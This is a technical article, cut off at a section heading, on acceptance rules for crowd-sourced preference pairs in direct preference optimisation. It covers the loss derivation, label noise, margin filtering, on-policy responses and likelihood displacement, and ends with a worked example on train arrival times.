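# Quality control and acceptance rules for crowd-sourced preference pairs in direct preference optimisation

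## How direct preference optimisation learns from a preference pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. The marked response is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The labels often come from people outside the team that trains the model, such as paid crowd workers, volunteers or the product's own users. Some of these labels mark the worse response as better, so the team needs an acceptance rule, which is a stated test for deciding which pairs, contributors or batches enter training. Which errors the rule must catch depends on how a single pair changes the model, and this can be derived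 with fairly short mathematics.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to improve a model using comparisons. RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical quality score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses. DPO replaces both stages with one loss on the preference pairs. In the paper's tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was at least as effective as RLHF. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, people needed until about autumn 2023 to work out which data and settings made DPO work, so adoption was slower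 than the method's simplicity might suggest.

Developers of frontier models have since moved away from DPO. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe 2024 as the year when open recipes settled on three steps: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the recorded conversation that accompanies the survey, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers observes that DPO starts to drop out of the leading recipes with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Most developers moved preferences into the reward for the reinforcement learning stage, and he names Olmo 3, from late 2025, as the exception. This account is based on published technical reports, so it covers closed laboratories poorly. Developers of small models still use DPO. The *Limite 1B*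 (2026) report describes a short DPO run after a long distillation stage (training on another model's outputs) and before reinforcement learning. Acceptance rules for DPO pairs therefore matter most to teams that build small or open models, though much of the work also applies to reward models, which commonly learn from the same kind of pairs through a loss of the same form.

### From a comparison to a loss

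DPO starts from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, and the derivation below relies on this.

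RLHF estimates r from the labels and then looks for a model with a high average score that stays close to where it began. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives response y to prompt x. Write π_ref(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model, a fixed copy that is usually the model before DPO. RLHF maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β makes movement expensive. This problem has an exact solution:

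π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to give the score in terms of the model:

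r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

They then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β · log Z(x), and the awkward term cancels. What is left gives the probability of a preference from two language models alone. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the DPO loss on a pair is

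loss = −log σ(u), where u = β · [ log( π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ]

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become since the reference model. Multiplied by β it is the implicit reward, the score that the language model itself now encodes. So u is the reward margin of the pair under the implicit reward. On the first step the model and the reference are identical, u is zero for every pair, and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, whatever its label.

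### The weight on a pair

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gradient gives that direction:

gradient of the loss = −β · σ(−u) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x) ]

The symbol ∇ denotes the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−u) is the weight on the pair. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response, exactly 0.5 when the rewards are equal, and close to 0 when the reward is much higher for the chosen response. Pairs that the model orders contrary to the label therefore dominate training, while those it already orders as the label does come to have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because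 a version without it could cause the language model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Lambert points out that the chosen response can therefore become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. He illustrates this with a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widens although the log-probability of the chosen response can drift down. A label records only which of the two responses was preferred, so accepting a pair does not guarantee that the model will produce more responses like the chosen one.

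Suppose β = 0.1 and response A is better than response B. Partway through training, A has a log-ratio of +2 and B has one of −3. A is now about 7.4 times as likely under the model as under the reference model, and B is about a twentieth as likely. If the label correctly marks A as chosen, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, the subtraction is reversed and the margin is 0.1 × (−3 − 2) = −0.5.

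| Label | Margin u | Loss | Weight σ(−u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (A chosen) | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Flipped (B chosen) | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

At a margin u of 0.5, a flipped label has about 1.65 times the weight of a correct one and pushes the model in the opposite direction. The ratio of the two weights is always e^u, so it grows as training increases the margin. Once correct labels on similar pairs have raised the margin to 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.119 and a flipped one has 0.881, a ratio of 7.4. No weight can exceed 1, which limits the effect of one mislabelled pair in a single step, but the weight of correctly labelled pairs shrinks as the margin grows.

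A wrong label and a correct label that the model has not yet learned can have the same weight. If B were really the better response and the model had not learned this yet, a correct label would have a loss of 0.974 and a weight of 0.622, the same as the mistaken click. A high loss is some reason to look at a pair again, but on its own it is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

### No reward model to inspect first

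In RLHF, the labels train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model. A team can test the reward model on held-out comparisons, read the cases where its ranking contradicts the label, and fix the data before using it to train the language model. The team can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) argues for bringing back explicit reward models partly because developers can regularise them (keep them from fitting the data too closely) and understand them.

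DPO does not train a separate reward model that a team could inspect before training the policy (the language model being optimised). Its implicit reward is based on the ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response, so it develops only as the policy trains. A team can compute implicit margins after a run to look for suspicious pairs, but those pairs have already shaped the policy, and removing their influence requires another run. Because all pairs update the same parameters, correct labels on similar prompts can outweigh a wrong one, but a team cannot check whether they did until it has trained the policy.

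Bad labels can also enter through the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the responses as the reference. When they lacked that model, as can happen with a public dataset, they trained a reference on the chosen responses. A flipped label then counts twice, because the worse response is used first as a training example for the reference and then as the winner in the DPO loss.

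Teams that want an inspection stage have to add one. Fisch and colleagues trained explicit reward models on the preference labels, then fitted the language model's log-ratios to the differences in reward scores instead of to the yes-or-no labels. This keeps most of DPO's simplicity because the scores need computing only once, before the language model trains. The method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data. Llama 3 used a lighter arrangement in 2024. According to Interconnects' summary, each of its six rounds used a reward model to filter sampled responses and ended with DPO.

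Scoring pairs with a separate reward model also gives some idea of how many need inspection. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this for five open DPO datasets. In four of them, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining pairs are not necessarily mislabelled, since the reward model also makes mistakes and some paired responses are nearly identical. Plain DPO would still train on all of them as if their labels were certain.

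### Labels treated as certain

A dataset row holds a chosen response and a rejected response, but no record of how close the choice was. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five people voting on a pair. Standard practice turns a 3 to 2 split into the same row as a 5 to 0 vote, and DPO then widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses without accounting for the difference in agreement.

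*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known theoretical objection to DPO, which concerns how far training widens the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 80% corresponds to a score difference of log 4, about 1.39, but a preference of 100% corresponds to an infinite difference, because σ reaches 1 only at infinity. The best model for data with 100% preferences therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero for every value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model, which should prevent this, has no effect on the end point.

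Few preferences are unanimous across a population, but a small sample can easily be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A, three people asked about the pair will all pick A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. When a pair has many labels, the gradients from the flipped labels oppose those from the rest. If a share ε of the labels is flipped (the noise rate), the gradients cancel where the margin u satisfies σ(u) = 1 − ε, which gives a margin of 1.39 for ε = 0.2. With one label, the pair provides no opposing gradient, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

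Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem, even though its reward models learn from the same yes-or-no labels, because reward models underfit in practice. Their scores stay finite where the exact solution would be infinite, so the language model trained on them is less extreme. DPO loses this benefit because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one:

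IPO loss = ( log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β) )²

IPO trains the model towards a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between the log-ratios and stops widening the gap once it reaches that target. For β = 0.1 the target is 5, the same as the gap in the example above. A correct label on that pair would therefore have an IPO loss of zero and leave the model unchanged, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap with a weight of 0.378. A flipped label would still cause a large update under IPO, because the gap would be −5 and the target +5. IPO limits how far any label can move the model, but it does not identify which labels are wrong. Other losses include an assumed noise rate in the formula.

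The experiments behind the objection are tiny. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used an artificial problem with three possible actions in place of a language model, trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. When one action won all its comparisons, DPO put all the probability on it at every strength of regularisation they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when regularisation was strong. Fisch and colleagues prove that the margin goes to infinity for any β in an idealised case where no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. Changing β can slow this growth but not stop it. A model can even minimise the loss while giving almost no probability to the chosen responses and nearly all of it to text that appears nowhere in the training set.

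A real training run stops long before it reaches the infinite limit, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit the effect. Fisch and colleagues reply that the idealised case is closer to practice than it looks, because preference datasets typically have one label per pair, or a few at most, and the models have billions of parameters. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) repeats the objection as a reason for using an IPO loss, arguing that DPO's implicit reward has no upper bound and can outweigh the penalty. The objection is probably best read as describing the direction of training, in that each further pass over the data moves the model towards complete confidence in the labels, whether or not they are correct. How much harm this does in a real run has to be measured.

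### Who supplies the labels

Contributors to crowd-sourced pairs fall into three groups, and the practical difference between them is how much control the collecting team has.

Preference pairs conventionally come from paid annotators. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe how major companies employ full-time teams of them, at a cost that limits the scale. Because the employer pays the annotators, it can check their work. It decides which comparisons each person sees, and it can include gold questions (comparisons with a known answer), ask for the same judgement twice, and stop sending work to someone who fails. The weakness is that annotators may lack the relevant knowledge. Prompts have become more varied as more people use language models, and an annotator may have no good way of telling which answer to a question about tax law or organic chemistry is right.

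Volunteers often take part because they want an open dataset or model to exist. An organiser can still choose the comparisons and include gold questions, but cannot withhold pay, and volunteers who find the checks tedious can leave. Those who stay are also self-selected, so their tastes may not match those of the model's eventual users.

The third group is users who label in passing. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. Cai and Li argue that such users are the best judges available, since they wrote the query and know what they wanted from it. But they have no reason to take care, and some will click whichever answer gets them back to work. The usual checks are hard to apply because the platform does not choose the query, so it cannot plant one with a known answer, and it cannot require anyone to answer twice. Having experts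 review each prompt and its responses would be impractical at that scale. Each pair therefore tends to get a single label from a user whose attention nobody checked, and DPO's assumption that labels are certain is least justified for these pairs.

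## Deciding what makes a pair usable

A team that crowd-sources preference pairs needs a written specification of a usable pair before collection starts. Without one, each reviewer uses their own standard, and nobody can explain later why the team dropped a pair. Most of the specification follows from the DPO loss.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Both responses answer the same prompt | The term β · log Z(x) cancels only within one prompt |
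| One response is better than the other | Training widens the margin in whichever direction the label points |
| The better response is good in itself | Training draws the model towards the chosen responses |
| The responses differ mainly in what the team wants to teach | The model picks up any regular difference between chosen and rejected responses |
| Both responses resemble what the model can produce | Penalising a mistake that the model never makes changes little |

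The requirements on prompt and direction follow from the algebra, while the other three rest on experiments. Most of these experiments use open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and most use scores from another model instead of human labels.

### A shared prompt and a direction

The prompt is everything the model sees before it responds, including earlier turns of the conversation. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, each example contains a dialogue history followed by two candidate replies. A contributor who reads only the last message is judging the replies against a different prompt, so the label may be wrong for the full dialogue.

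Ties are a more common problem. When contributors find two responses equally good, they may choose at random. If many people label the pair, their opposing labels keep the margin near zero, which is correct for equally good responses. With a single label, training widens the margin in favour of a randomly chosen response. These random choices tend to cancel out across a large dataset, but if contributors break ties in the same way, for example by picking the longer response, the model learns to write longer responses. Letting contributors record a tie or a weak preference keeps many of these pairs out of the training data.

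Asking more people to label each pair is an expensive way to find ties. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many labels it takes to estimate the share of people who prefer one response to within ten percentage points. At 95% confidence, an evenly split pair needs 97 labels and a 90–10 pair needs 35. Hardly anyone can pay for that many labels, which is why many acceptance rules rely on a model's score for each response instead.

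### The chosen response sets the level

A pair can have a perfectly clear direction and still consist of two poor responses. To find out how much this matters, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimises the DPO loss for a given set of pairs, without assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ ( π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

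Here π_c is the distribution of chosen responses and π_r is the distribution of rejected ones. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling to sum to one. Responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected gain probability. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_r and π_ref cancel and the trained model reproduces the chosen responses, so we shouldn't expect its output to be much better than they are.

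The formula also suggests why the rejected responses might matter less. Two very different sets of rejected responses can give similar ratios where chosen responses are common, as long as the sets differ only where chosen responses are rare. The derivation treats chosen and rejected responses as independent draws, but in a labelled comparison the label depends on both, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

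Pan and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. For each prompt, they used a reward model to rank five responses from "best" to "worst". They built datasets from different tiers and trained a model on each. The figures below are for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They give the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

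| Chosen (rejected is always "worst") | Win rate | Rejected (chosen is always "best") | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8% | High | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | Medium | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | 36.5% | Worst | 36.5% |

Improving the chosen response added 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one added 2.9. Scores on the other benchmarks changed less, and less consistently. Every DPO run on prompts from Open Assistant, a smaller dataset, lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The score fell by 7.8 points when "low" responses were chosen over "worst" ones, and by 2.0 points when "best" responses were chosen over "worst" ones.

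When the chosen response is better, the gap between it and the rejected response is usually wider too, so Pan and colleagues measured the two effects separately. With the gap held roughly constant, raising the chosen response's reward by 2 to 3 units added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the win rate. With the chosen responses held fixed, widening the gap by 1.6 to 3.2 units added 0.8 to 1.4 points. Per unit of reward, improving the chosen response therefore added roughly 2 to 4 points, while widening the gap added less than 1.

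*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with the same base model and a different scorer. It collected responses from 17 open models and used a 70-billion-parameter LLM judge to score each from 0 to 9. It then compared datasets with similar score gaps but different scores for the chosen response. Pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points overall, and by 17.1 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

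Some of that advantage may come from the prompts. Responses to hard prompts get low scores, so a threshold on the chosen score also changes which prompts stay in the dataset. The tier experiment avoids this because every prompt has a response in every tier. This is also a problem for acceptance rules in practice, since a strict threshold will discard the prompts that the model handles worst. Getting better responses to those prompts takes more work than deleting them, but it's probably the better fix.

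When excellent responses are available, most of the benefit of DPO comes from imitating them. Pan and colleagues tested a version of DPO in which the chosen responses were fixed and the rejected ones were sampled from the model as it trained. They prove that for small β this is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. It reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback, against 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. Crowd-sourced comparisons are more useful when nobody knows in advance which responses are good.

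A contributor can only choose between the responses shown, so even a careful choice between two bad answers doesn't produce a good pair. In addition to the comparison, the specification therefore needs an absolute check, such as asking whether the better response is good enough to send to a user.

### How far apart the responses should be

Many acceptance rules filter pairs by reward margin (the gap between the two responses' scores), but the best margin differs across published experiments.

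Lin and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest Preference Difference, which is the absolute difference between two rewards. They argue that a yes-or-no label distorts the loss least when the underlying preference is close to unanimous. The formula behind this argument multiplies two averages as if they were unrelated, although both depend on the same reward difference, so the experiments are stronger evidence. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each version's answers with the dataset's chosen responses.

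| Training data for DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 53.1% |
| All pairs | 66.8% |
| Best random subset (90% of pairs) | 62.2% |
| Best filtered subset (60% with the largest differences) | 73.6% |

This is the most relevant of the margin experiments for crowd-sourcing because people supplied the labels, but there are reasons for caution. The table reports the best proportion for each method, which inflates the results for both subsets. Calculating the differences for DPO requires first training a DPO model on the dataset, so the filter adds a training run and its scores come from a model that has already fitted the labels. The metric is also an absolute value, so the filter keeps pairs that the scorer ranks strongly against their labels.

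He and colleagues favour moderate margins. On their 0–9 scale, pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 outperformed those with a margin of 1 by an average of 1.29 points, and those with a margin of 4 or more by 5.42 points.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model. They selected seven responses per prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. Then they trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest stopped helping or made results worse as the number of samples grew. Results were generally best when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct,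 pairing it with a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points better than the usual practice.

The experiments agree that pairs with small margins are less useful. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge a sample of HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each, it agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest margins, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Xiao and colleagues got a win rate of only 34.6% when the two responses were two and one standard deviations above the mean, 13.5 points below the best pairing, which used the same chosen response. The size of the margin therefore matters a good deal more when margins are small than the 0.8 to 1.4 points above would suggest, probably because Pan and colleagues never tested pairs this close together. They do acknowledge that DPO learns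 little from nearly identical responses.

The studies disagree about large margins, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how each team obtained its responses. The responses in Lin and colleagues' pairs were never very far apart in reward. In their reinforcement learning runs on Llama-2-7B, the average reward difference was 1.28 before filtering and 1.89 afterwards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, differences of that size mean the better response is preferred 78% and 87% of the time, so a "large" margin in HH-RLHF still leaves some room for disagreement. He and colleagues used models of very different strength. One averaged 3.6 out of 9, while most of the others averaged between 6 and 7, so many of their widest margins presumably involve a response that almost any model could beat. With 200 samples per prompt, the lowest-scoring response is also an outlier, about 2.75 standard deviations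 below the mean on average if the scores are normally distributed.

The scorers matter too, but mainly because their units differ. A gap of 2 on a 0–9 scale can't be converted into a gap in a reward model's output, and reward models also differ from one another. Changing the scorer within a single study design made less difference. He and colleagues found the same pattern with another judge and another set of prompts, and the method Xiao and colleagues recommend also worked with a second reward model. None of these studies ran all the scorers on the same pool of responses, so this explanation is likely but not established.

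The exact figure of two standard deviations doesn't deserve much weight either. For teams that can't sample 200 responses, Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the lowest-scoring of five. If scores are normally distributed, that response averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, yet the method worked well, so the optimum is probably broad. A sensible specification sets a minimum margin to exclude near-ties and calls for caution with extremely large margins. Both limits should come from the team's own data, not from another scorer's numbers.

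### Differences nobody meant to teach

Two responses can differ by the right amount but in ways unrelated to quality. Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones use bullet points, and this has nothing to do with their quality. At β = 1, the formula for π_DPO multiplies the probability of bulleted responses by 1.5 and divides that of the others by 1.5, so the odds of getting bullet points more than double.

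Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, looked for such differences by asking GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in samples from several datasets. Only 36% to 43% of these differences both concerned quality and favoured the chosen response. The rest included differences in tone and writing style. They then compared a model's answers before and after DPO. The mix of differences between those answers, including irrelevant ones, resembled the mix in the model's training pairs.

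Their metric, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), estimates how much of the total difference between two responses is useful:

DCRM = ( σ(r) − 0.5 ) / ( e + p + 1 )

The numerator depends on the reward margin, r. The numerator is zero for a tie and approaches 0.5 as the margin grows. In the denominator, e is the edit distance, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. p is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The 1 keeps the denominator from reaching zero.

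Two pairs that each have a reward margin of 1 have the same DCRM numerator, 0.231. If the responses in the first pair differ by 40 edits and 9 units of log-probability, its DCRM is 0.231 / 50, or 0.0046. If those in the second differ by 430 edits and 69 units, its DCRM is 0.231 / 500, or 0.00046. A plain margin filter would treat the pairs alike, but the first scores ten times higher on DCRM.

Across the training runs, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. Using DCRM to choose new pairs from the same pool of responses raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on its own responses, from 22.8% to 24.8%. For an older 7-billion-parameter model, it made almost no difference (22.36% to 22.41%). When the reward margin was left out of the metric, that model's result fell to 14.8%,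 because the metric then favoured pairs with the smallest differences, which are mostly useless.

Edit distance is a crude measure of irrelevant differences between responses. If one person explains an idea well and another explains it badly, their wording will differ throughout, and DCRM counts all of those differences against the pair. DCRM is best used to rank alternative pairs for the same prompt, since a fixed cut-off across prompts would probably penalise long answers.

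Pairing responses from different models can also introduce unwanted differences. Huang and Goyal paired responses from Gemma-2-9B, the stronger model, with responses from Mistral-7B. They labelled one dataset with a reward model and another by always marking Gemma's response as preferred. With the small Llama model, the reward model's labels raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 14.2% to 20.0%, while always choosing Gemma lowered it to 10.3%. The reward model had chosen Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs, so always choosing Gemma reversed roughly 30% of the labels. It also meant that Gemma's habits, such as using more emojis, perfectly predicted the label, and the trained model adopted them. The experiment can't separate these causes, but either is a good reason not to infer the label from which system wrote the response.

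A narrower goal makes the unwanted differences easier to control. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop small document-reading models from repeating the same text until they hit the length limit. They had an LLM judge score five transcriptions of each of 23,726 documents, which gave 237,260 possible pairs. After filtering, they kept 49,170 pairs (about 21%), deliberately retaining looping outputs as rejected responses wherever they could.

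DPO on these pairs cut the rate of looping in a 3-billion-parameter model from 1.61% to 0.20% and slightly improved transcription quality. On the 496-page benchmark, however, that is a fall from only eight pages to one. The evidence is firmer for a 4-billion-parameter model, where looping fell from about 80 pages to 20. Another model's transcriptions got worse. Cardoso and colleagues also report no run on the unfiltered pairs, so it isn't clear how much the filtering contributed.

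### Responses the model could have written

Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from anywhere else. On-policy responses are attractive because they contain errors the model actually makes. Huang and Goyal found that Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 22.4% on AlpacaEval after training on its own responses, compared with 15.9% with Gemma's and 15.5% with Mistral's. But their smaller Llama model scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval with Gemma's responses than with its own, and lower on Arena-Hard.

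Mixed pairs may be better still. He and colleagues got their best results by pairing one on-policy response with one off-policy response, which beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. But the on-policy response has to be the preferred one in some of the pairs. The averages below cover three benchmarks.

| Make-up of the pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 16.9 |
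| One response of each kind, either can win | 29.4 |
| On-policy response always wins | 23.4 |
| Off-policy response always wins | 15.9 |

In the last arrangement, every pair trained the model away from its own way of writing, and it ended up slightly worse than before DPO. He and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise the source of a response and ignores its quality, which is much the same failure as with the blanket rule in favour of Gemma.

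This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' good results with fixed chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones. A likely explanation is that they kept resampling the rejected responses, which came to resemble the chosen ones as the model improved. The model therefore had no fixed style to move away from. In a separate test, they mixed on-policy rejected responses into an existing dataset. A 10% share raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

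Users who label responses while using a product supply on-policy pairs, as long as both responses come from the model the team will train. Pairs from a public dataset or an older version of the product need checking. A simple test is to measure how well the preferred response can be predicted from which system wrote each one. If responses from one system win nearly every time, the team should rebalance the pairs before training.

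### When the chosen response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for the effect Lambert illustrates, in which the chosen response loses probability while the loss falls. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a probability of 0.30, and after training they have 0.20 and 0.02. With β = 0.1, the margin has grown from 0 to 0.23 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.585, so the run looks healthy. But the two responses together have lost 0.38 of probability, which has gone to other responses that may not be in the dataset.

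Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. In tests with a single prompt and one-token responses, they found that when the chosen and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens with the largest gains in probability often had the opposite meaning. This suggests that training on a pair whose chosen and rejected responses both refuse a dangerous request could make the model more likely to comply.

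*DPO-Shift* (2025) compared a model before and after DPO on test data and found that full responses, both chosen and rejected, had also become much less likely. Mathematics is especially vulnerable because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, a maths problem has few correct responses, so probability that leaves one of them can easily end up on a wrong answer. The paper cites several earlier reports that DPO weakens reasoning.

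There is less agreement about the cause. The same paper lists similarity between the two responses, the effects of earlier fine-tuning, limited model capacity and the squeezing effect. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the squeezing effect occurs when the push against rejected responses dominates training and concentrates probability on whichever token was already the most likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests a possible mechanism for the role of similarity. A training step that raised the probability of one response also raised the probability of others with a similar meaning, but barely affected unrelated ones. When chosen and rejected responses are close in meaning, lowering the probability of one may therefore lower the other's too.

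Razin and colleagues' remedy is a filter. Their CHES score measures how close the two responses are in the model's internal representations, and the filter removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Later work has tended to leave the data alone and change the training:

- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the penalty for leaving the reference model. Its new loss was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks and reduced displacement, although the theory covers only the ideal end point of training.
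- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser.
- *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* studies a loss with an added term for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In one run the chosen responses' implicit reward hardly moved, staying between −0.07 and 0.05, while the rejected responses' reward fell to −14.2.

Adding a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss makes the quality of the chosen response even more important, because the term trains the model to copy that response directly. If the label is wrong, the model learns to copy the worse response.

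This is in tension with DCRM, which gives its highest scores to pairs that differ very little in wording. The evidence does not quite conflict, because the responses in the pairs that Huang and Goyal selected still differed by 339 to 458 edits on average. But a pair that differs by one word could score very well on DCRM while carrying the greatest risk of displacement. Teams using plain DPO should probably treat such near-duplicates with suspicion, especially in safety data, where the opposite of the chosen response can be dangerous.

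### Four pairs for one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "My train leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When do I arrive?" The correct answer is 17:25. Contributors return these four pairs:

| Pair | Marked better | Marked worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | "You arrive at 17:25." | "Your train gets in at 17:25." | Leave out |
| Two bad answers | "You arrive at 17:15." | "You arrive at 16:85." | Leave out and find a correct response |
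| Length only | "Happy to help! Arrival times can be fiddly, but adding the journey to the departure time gives 17:25. Have a lovely trip!" | "You arrive at 17:25." | Leave out |
| Sound | "Two hours after 14:50 is 16:50. Ten more minutes make 17:00, and the last 25 bring you to 17:25." | "14 + 2 is 16 and 50 + 35 is 85, so you arrive at 17:15." | Accept |

A tied pair meets every requirement except that neither response is better. A reward model will rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so there will usually be some margin even in a tie, and only a minimum margin would exclude the pair. Collecting more labels would also reveal the tie, but would cost more.

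In the pair of bad answers, 17:15 is the better one because it is at least a time of day. Careful contributors might all agree on that, and the pair could pass a margin filter. But accepting it would train the model to prefer one wrong answer to another. The team can still use 17:15 by pairing it with a correct response. The original comparison might also help to train a reward model, which has to rank poor responses as well as good ones.

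Whether the length pair is usable depends on what the team wants. Both answers are correct, and the contributor may sincerely have preferred the friendlier one. If the team wants a warmer tone, the pair is usable, though one with less padding would be a clearer example. If the team wants brevity, the label marks the wrong answer as preferred. If the specification doesn't mention tone or length, the contributor who labels the pair decides.

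In the sound pair, the chosen response is correct and shows its working. The responses are similar in length and neither has a distinctive style, so the main thing the model can learn is how to carry minutes into the next hour. They also take different routes to the answer, so they aren't near-duplicates. The team still needs to check whether the model makes this kind of mistake, which it can do by sampling a few of the model's answers to the prompt.

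## Collecting comparisons so that they can be checked

Whether a team can apply its specification depends on what it records while contributors are making their choices. A file containing only chosen and rejected responses is not enough to distinguish a careless contributor from one with unusual tastes. Almost none of the missing information can be recovered later. Some of it costs almost nothing to collect, such as which response appeared on the left, while some is expensive, such as a second opinion on every pair.

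### The question and the possible answers

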